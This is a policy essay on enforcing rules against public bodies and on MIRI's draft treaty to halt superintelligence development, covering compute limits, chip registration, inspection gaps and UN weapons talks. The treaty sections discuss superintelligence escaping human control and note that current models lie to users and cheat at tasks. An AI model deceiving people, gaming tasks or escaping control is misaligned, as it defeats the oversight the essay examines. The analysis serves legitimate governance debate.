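The hazardous waste law also has a narrow security exemption, which lets the president exempt a particular federal site for a year at a time if this is in the "paramount interest" of the country. In the 1990s, workers sued over the burning of toxic waste at Area 51, the secret air force base near Groom Lake, Nevada. President Clinton exempted the base from any requirement to disclose classified information about its waste, and later presidents renewed the exemption. Even a narrow exemption can therefore defeat the people a law is meant to protect. Still, a president has to name the site and sign the exemption again each year, whereas intelligence services in Europe are outside the AI Act without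 anyone having to justify it.

### Why federal agencies seldom sue each other

The EPA can sue a company or a city, but it almost never sues another federal department. The Justice Department would normally have to represent both sides. Courts decide only genuine disputes between opposing parties, and it is doubtful that two agencies under the same president qualify. A 1978 executive order instead sends unresolved pollution disputes between agencies to the White House budget office.

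The EPA can also order a federal agency to clean up hazardous waste and, under some laws, fine it without going to court. But the head of the agency can ask to meet the head of the EPA before a hazardous waste order becomes final, and the president can dismiss either of them.

States and private groups are important enforcers because they don't answer to the president. In 2011 the TVA settled claims by the EPA, four states and three environmental groups over its coal plants. It agreed to spend an estimated $3 billion to $5 billion on pollution controls and to pay a $10 million penalty. An AI law that left enforcement against federal laboratories entirely to another federal agency would lose this outside pressure.

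### Britain's policy of reprimands

Data protection in Britain provides a second test. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator in the Clearview case, can fine public bodies as well as companies. In June 2022 John Edwards, then the Information Commissioner, announced a two-year trial in which the ICO would fine public bodies only for the most serious breaches and otherwise rely on warnings, orders and reprimands (published criticisms that carry no penalty). In a letter published by the ICO (2022), Edwards argued that fines come out of the budget for public services, so the victims of a breach "get punished twice".

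The ICO's *Post-implementation review* (2024) reports that the ICO issued 60 reprimands to public bodies during the trial, 54% more than in the previous two years. Fines totalled £1.2 million, and the ICO estimated that they might otherwise have reached £23.2 million. The larger figure is uncertain because the bodies could have argued for reductions.

| Public body | Breach | Fine first considered | Outcome |
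|---|---|---|---|
| Department for Education | A third party used a database of learners' records for commercial purposes | £10 million | Reprimand |
| Police Service of Northern Ireland | Released a spreadsheet with details of its workforce | £5.6 million | £750,000 |
| Hackney Council | Attackers encrypted 440,000 files | £1.35 million | Reprimand |
| Ministry of Defence | Disclosed the email addresses of people eligible for relocation from Afghanistan | £700,000 | £350,000 |

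Reprimands had some effect on central government, where the ICO also met senior officials regularly. After the ICO criticised the Department for Work and Pensions for failing to redact a document, seven of ten departments surveyed said they had changed their own procedures. Ten of 22 data protection officers in central and devolved government had introduced or improved procedures because of the policy.

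Elsewhere in the public sector, many officers had barely heard of the reprimands. Several said the weaker threat of a fine made it harder to get money and attention for data protection. One had kept quiet about the policy so that colleagues would go on fearing a fine.

The review is limited because the ICO's own economists wrote it, although they had not worked on the policy, and because it relied heavily on what a small number of officials said about themselves. In both years of the trial, reports of data breaches rose in every part of the public sector except central government. This could mean that meetings with senior officials helped, but reports can also rise because organisations become more honest or suffer more attacks.

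The argument that fines punish victims twice is also weaker for some bodies than for others. The Department for Work and Pensions told the reviewers that it couldn't stop serving its customers, and that the money for a fine would ultimately come from the Treasury. But a police force said that a fine would leave it less money for supporting victims. A fine harms the public only when the body itself loses the money, which is also when the fine deters. The policy therefore gives up the most deterrence at councils, hospitals and police forces, where the ICO also did least to replace it.

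### The critics and the cases since

The ICO made the policy permanent in November 2025. Its *Regulating for impact with our public sector approach* (2025) defends the policy by arguing that the regulator can put pressure on public bodies through senior officials, parliamentary committees and Parliament. Its *Public sector approach* (2025) acknowledges that a fine might damage charities' services in the same way, but does not extend the leniency to them. A charity's finances can still reduce its fine. The ICO therefore treats non-profits more like companies than like the state, which is rare for a regulator.

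Dozens of academics, lawyers and campaign groups asked Parliament that month to investigate the ICO. Their letter, Open Rights Group's *Information Commissioner’s Performance* (2025), objected in particular to the ICO's decision not to formally investigate a second Afghan data breach at the Ministry of Defence, which affected about 19,000 people. They linked weak enforcement to an 11% rise in reported breaches, but that link is unproven, partly because they also complained that the ICO had become less active against companies. Their complaint about the ministry is much stronger, since a reprimand can hardly deter a body that has already been fined for a similar mistake.

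Edwards resigned in June 2026 after an investigation into his workplace conduct, according to the ICO (2026), but the reprimands have continued. ICO's *ACRO reprimanded following cyber security failings* describes a police records office where a hacker may have accessed the data of 10,920 people. The ICO did not fine the office, noting that the hacker never got into its core systems, but it fined a private water company £963,900 after an attack, according to Mondaq's *Fine Of Nearly £1m By ICO Against South Staffordshire*. That breach affected more than 633,000 people, so the two cases don't prove that the ICO favours public bodies.

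In a smaller case, the ICO's decision to reprimand Staffordshire Police rather than fine it is harder to defend. The ICO's *Action taken against Staffordshire Police after victim's address wrongly disclosed* reports that the force gave a domestic abuse victim's new address to the alleged abuser. The ICO's own policy lists a threat to life among the signs that a breach may deserve a fine.

### Tools for enforcing rules on public bodies

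The first requirement is inspectors from outside the agency. The largest gap in Konisky and Teodoro's water data was in monitoring, where the law relies on utilities to test themselves and report the results. A 2011 federal audit also found that states did not report many violations to the EPA. An AI law that covered government laboratories would therefore need outside testers with the right security clearances, instead of relying on the laboratories' own reports.

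Publishing the findings can work better than the British experience suggests. Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied a rule that made larger water utilities in Massachusetts mail a yearly water quality report to every customer. They estimated that the rule cut total violations by 30% to 44%. A reprimand on a regulator's website reaches far fewer of the people affected. Officials also often control what the public can learn. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence session* (2025), the British government completed a review of major public sector data breaches in 2023 but published it only in August 2025, after a committee chair asked for it. In October 2026 ministers declined to name the departments that had not yet adopted basic data protection practices, as UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) reports.

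Binding orders are stronger because they require a particular change by a particular date. In 1985 a federal judge began supervising the clean-up of Boston Harbor, where public treatment plants had discharged barely treated sewage for decades. The state's new water authority built a treatment plant costing about $3.8 billion, and customers paid for most of it through higher bills. The order succeeded partly because it gave the authority's managers a reason for raising rates that politicians could not easily overrule. In September 2026 the ICO similarly ordered London's Metropolitan Police to improve its checks on outside technology, test them regularly and report on its progress, after officers had used an unapproved app to share details of suspected shoplifters.

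Personal liability affects officials who would not feel a fine on their agency. In 1989 a jury convicted three civilian engineers of hazardous waste crimes at the army's Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, where they worked on chemical weapons. An appeals court held that the government's immunity did not protect them. They received probation and community service, but a criminal record is a serious threat to a professional. Such cases are rare and difficult. Michigan prosecutors charged more than a dozen officials over lead in Flint's publicly controlled drinking water supply, and none went to prison. Criminal liability also suits deliberate violations better than the ordinary carelessness behind most data breaches. The ICO's reviewers recorded a milder suggestion for such breaches, that the senior official responsible for a department's money should have to explain the worst ones to members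 of parliament.

Budget conditions deal most directly with the problem that Konisky and Teodoro identified. Under the American hazardous waste law, a president can't exempt an agency for lack of money unless the president asked Congress for that money and Congress refused, which makes it harder for an agency to use a lack of funds as an excuse. The Federal Facility Compliance Act also generally requires states to spend the fines they collect from federal agencies on environmental protection.

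In the ICO's *Summary of responses to our consultation on the revised approach*, some respondents proposed that a British public body should have to spend the amount of its fine on fixing its data protection. The ICO replied that it probably lacks the power to require this, but Parliament could grant it. The body's managers would lose control of the money, which would give them a reason to avoid the breach. The victims would get better protection instead of a poorer service.

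## Proposed treaties that would limit AI development by everyone

A few researchers have drafted treaties that would bind AI developers in every country, including governments, whereas pollution and data protection laws bind public bodies one country at a time. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could escape human control.

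The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit everyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely, which might take decades. It defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human abilities that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

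### Limits on training, chips and research

The draft limits training by the number of operations it takes.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Advance report, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 operations | Banned |

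The ban would start at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws and a tenth of the EU's. Those laws only require developers to test, secure or report on their models. A training run of 10^24 operations costs about $1 million, according to MIRI. Apertus, the open model from two Swiss universities, took roughly six times as many operations, so the universities could not legally train it again under the ban.

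For a training run that needs approval, the developer would have to report its code, its data and the planned number of operations, and use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors could ask for copies of the model during training, and an international technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. That body could also make exceptions, even above 10^24 operations, for activities such as safety tests, medical technology and self-driving cars. The exceptions would depend on the activity, so a company and an army could both apply.

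Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that developers had trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. They would limit only further training, because they accept that nobody can take back published weights. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also sets a limit on computing power that no country could exceed. But it would ban possessing and using systems above the limit as well as building them, so governments would have to act against anyone who had downloaded one.

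The MIRI draft would require anyone with more than 16 H100s, a data centre chip made by Nvidia, or the equivalent, to keep them in a registered facility open to inspectors. Owners would still own their chips and could use them remotely. Inspectors would also track new AI chips from the factory, which is practical because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

Limits on training would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computation. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, help developers spread training across unmonitored sites, or improve AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research to supervise and which to ban. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned research. Work on a particular application,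 such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

| Actor | Main demands |
|---|---|
| Governments | Obey the same limits, find and register chips, punish banned research, admit inspectors |
| Companies | Stop training frontier models, put large clusters under monitoring, let inspectors track chip production |
| Universities | Stop banned research and teaching, register larger clusters, get approval for medium-sized training runs |
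| Private persons | Nothing for ordinary computers, but the same limits on training, chips and research |

Unlike the EU AI Act, the draft treaty does not exempt armies or intelligence services. But it allows more automated checks and fewer visits by foreign inspectors at sensitive sites.

### How much hardware a person could own without registering it

The draft's limit of sixteen H100 chips is the same for every owner. According to CloudZero, a new H100 cost about $31,000 in the last quarter of 2026, and a server with eight of them cost $250,000 to $320,000. Sixteen chips bought separately would therefore cost about $496,000, close to the draft's 2025 estimate of $500,000.

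| Owner and hardware | Approximate price | Must the owner register it? |
|---|---|---|
| Person with two H100s | $62,000 | No |
| University group with two eight-chip servers | $500,000–$640,000 | No |
| University department with three such servers in one building | $750,000–$960,000 | Yes, all 24 chips |
| Company with 16 H100s at each of ten unconnected offices | $5 million–$6.4 million | No, unless it scattered them to avoid the rule |

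The draft also sets a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. The newer H200 is about as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the tenth H200 would take its owner over the limit. Laurent (2026), in *Data Center GPU Prices*, puts an H200 at $30,000 to $55,000, so a buyer could have to register after spending as little as $300,000. Scher and colleagues included the memory limit to stop people from training a large model across many small clusters.

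MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that the proposed limit of 16 H100s is about the size of the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. It also estimates that one H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers, so a household would need at least 48 typical home computers to reach the limit. The rule would therefore affect many university groups but hardly any hobbyists.

An owner below the registration limit would still have to obey the limits on training. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. At half that speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. A doctoral student with an unregistered cluster would therefore need American and Chinese inspectors to approve any training run much longer than a week.

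### The argument for leaving nobody out

Scher and colleagues think a superintelligence that escaped control could kill everyone, whoever had built it, so stopping nine in ten developers might save nobody. With other harms, a rule that covers nearly everyone usually prevents nearly all of the damage. If a law stops nine in ten data thieves, the remaining thief can hurt only the people they steal from. Scher and colleagues' conclusion rests on several premises, each of which has critics.

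The case for such a treaty assumes that superintelligence can be built, and soon enough for a treaty to matter. Scher and colleagues point to rapid recent progress and to the prospect of AI speeding up AI research. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead expected AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, and thought people could keep control of it by fairly familiar methods. AI's progress in 2026 counts against forecasts that its abilities would grow slowly, but it doesn't settle whether people can keep control of it.

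The case for such a treaty also depends on builders being unable to control what they build. Scher and colleagues argue that developers still can't reliably stop current models from lying to users or cheating at tasks, and that controlling a superintelligence would be far harder. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, believes that engineers can design safe objectives into such systems. Some AI companies hope to automate the necessary safety research. In a 2023 survey that the draft cites, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, while most gave a lower chance. If superintelligence can be controlled, it matters a great deal who builds it first, and a government that trusts itself with it has a reason to race.

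An exempt actor could build superintelligence only if it had the means and the will. This is plausible for a major government or a large company, but not for a charity with two servers, which the draft treaty would not require to register. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. A treaty that left out one capable actor would therefore still delay superintelligence, and the delay might be worthwhile.

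Delay is worth less if the ban has to last for decades. Suppose one exempt government has a 10% chance each year of building superintelligence. The chance that it has done so after *t* years is 1 − 0.9^*t*, which is 41% after five years and 88% after twenty. The 10% is invented, but with any constant yearly chance, the total chance keeps rising the longer the ban lasts.

Finally, the case for a ban depends on there being no adequate alternative. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient to attacks and accidents. Scher and colleagues reply that attackers may have the advantage with some technologies, such as biological weapons. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger thezvi explains how deterrence might work without a treaty: countries might avoid building superintelligence if each could detect and sabotage a rival's attempt.

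Anyone who accepts all these premises should want governments to obey the same limits as companies. The argument does not justify binding people who couldn't build anything dangerous, and the case for monitoring small computing clusters depends on how cheap training becomes.

### Finding hidden chips and secret state projects

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need power lines, cooling equipment and many staff. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100 chips. Governments could look for smaller ones through sales records, interviews with the technicians who build data centres, and undercover purchases. Sites with fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

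The draft's deadlines for registering clusters are inconsistent. One article gives countries 120 days to find and register every cluster of more than 16 H100s, but an appendix allows two years for those with fewer than 100. A hidden cluster of 100 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in 117 days, and its chips would draw about 70 kilowatts, less than a large supermarket uses. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters of 16 chips. According to the draft, smugglers may also have taken 100,000 to one million H100s into China.

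Once inspectors have found the chips, they must check what the chips are doing. With 2025 methods, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running one, so connecting chips with slow cables could prevent large training runs while letting people use existing models. Inspectors could also measure power use or repeat a sample of the declared computations. Scher (2025) acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

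Secret state projects are a greater problem, because a government that wanted to cheat would be in charge of searching its own territory. The draft therefore relies heavily on the United States and China spying on each other. It also offers asylum to whistleblowers and allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours.

However, under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, a surprise inspection would need the consent of every member of the Executive Council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China. Either country could therefore veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, so one country cannot block an inspection alone. Scher and colleagues could adopt that rule only if their council had more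 members.

A veto would at least arouse the other side's suspicion. If there is credible evidence of a superintelligence project, the draft lets any member country impose sanctions and, as a last resort, resort to sabotage or a military strike. Such threats might deter a small country, but using force against China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power over a data centre that inspectors had not been able to enter.

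### Progress below the limits

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in about four years a legal training run of 10^24 operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 today. At the sixfold rate mentioned earlier for falling training costs, this would take about two and a half years. A single discovery can also reduce the computation needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

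The draft's main answer is the ban on research. The technical body could also test newly trained models and, if it saw dangerous progress, immediately lower the limits for 30 days. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but they argue that without the ban even home computers would eventually become dangerous, and governments would have to monitor those too. They doubt such monitoring would be possible and consider it morally undesirable.

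The draft therefore protects the privacy of most computer owners by having officials watch a smaller group of researchers. The leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Officials could interview people who had worked on banned topics, monitor where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. This would be feasible for well-known researchers at large organisations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people developing a new method on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

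A research ban would also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons can be secret from the moment anyone works it out, even a private citizen. In 1979, the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the design of a hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on that principle. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A ban on teaching or publishing better training methods would restrict far more speech than a duty to register chips.

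Existing models create another gap, because people could use them to do the banned research. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing superintelligence. They warned that once models had that ability, inspectors would have to monitor how people used them as well as what people trained. MIRI later reported anecdotal evidence that AI was beginning to speed up development significantly inside AI companies. Developers have released much stronger models since August 2025, so a treaty would now need either this more intrusive monitoring or restrictions on some existing models.

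### Two governments in charge

The draft would give the United States and China great power over other countries. The two could amend the agreement without the consent of its other members, so Brazil, for example, could join but would have no vote on changes to the rules. A country that left would have to give up its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and would still face military action if it seemed to be developing superintelligence.

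Scher and colleagues reply that power would be even more concentrated if nobody intervened. They expect that a private company would then build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. Their draft would at least stop the two governments from training stronger models themselves, which would reduce the danger of a small group using secret AI to seize power. The council could also admit more members later.

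This reply is convincing if the two governments obey. But the council also needs unanimity to find that a country has broken the agreement, so neither government could use it to condemn the other. The other countries could not use the council to stop the two from relaxing the limits together. An independent court or a larger council would be a better check, although the United States and China might then refuse to join.

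### Montana's right to compute

Montana has gone in almost the opposite direction with its Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed on April 16, 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker*. The Montana Legislature's *Right to compute* (2025) allows the government to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and "narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The legislature based this right on property and free expression in its *Legislative findings* (2025).

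The act restrains government and protects private owners of any size, from a hobbyist to a company with 100,000 chips. It still allows some regulation, and BillTrack50 lists public safety, fraud prevention and protecting minors from harmful synthetic content among the interests that could justify a restriction. The act also requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy, though only after deploying the system, according to Montana Legislature's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025).

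If Montana copied the MIRI draft's registration rule into law, the law would probably be challenged in court. Preventing human extinction is a compelling interest, but the state would also have to show that it needed to register 24 chips in a university building. That would be difficult because MIRI says nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model. Given this uncertainty, Scher and colleagues favor low limits because proof might come too late, whereas under Montana's act the government should leave computer owners alone until it has better evidence.

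The act could not block a treaty that Congress had put into federal law, because federal law overrides state law, but it could stop Montana's own officials from acting before Congress did.

### The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have made some progress on a narrower agreement on autonomous weapons. They have been discussing it in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

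The convention's review conference ended on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that governments instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Any of the convention's 128 members can block a decision. Russia's procedural objections had already forced several meetings to be cancelled that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

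In October, 163 countries backed negotiations on autonomous weapons in a vote in a UN General Assembly committee, where no country has a veto. Supporters could therefore write a treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as other governments did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, and a treaty on autonomous weapons might also fail to bind the armies most likely to use them.

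These talks mainly concern what armed forces may use in war. Even a strict agreement would probably let a company train a powerful general-purpose model, and would not make a university register its chips. Some proposals go further, such as the International Committee of the Red Cross's call for countries to restrict the development of autonomous weapons as well as their use. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals could increasingly obtain autonomous weapons that target people. Existing rules forbid governments to transfer blinding lasers to anyone, including non-state groups, and a similar clause for autonomous weapons would help. But it would not stop someone from building such a weapon from a commercial drone and an open-weight model, so countries would also need criminal laws that cover individuals.

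The two kinds of agreement give governments different incentives. An army that keeps autonomous weapons may gain an advantage over one that gives them up. But if Scher and colleagues are right, nobody would gain by building a superintelligence that escaped control, so even rivals would have a reason to stop together. This would only persuade leaders who believe the danger is real. The MIRI draft could start with two governments instead of 128, but one would be the United States, which has just opposed binding limits on a single class of weapon.
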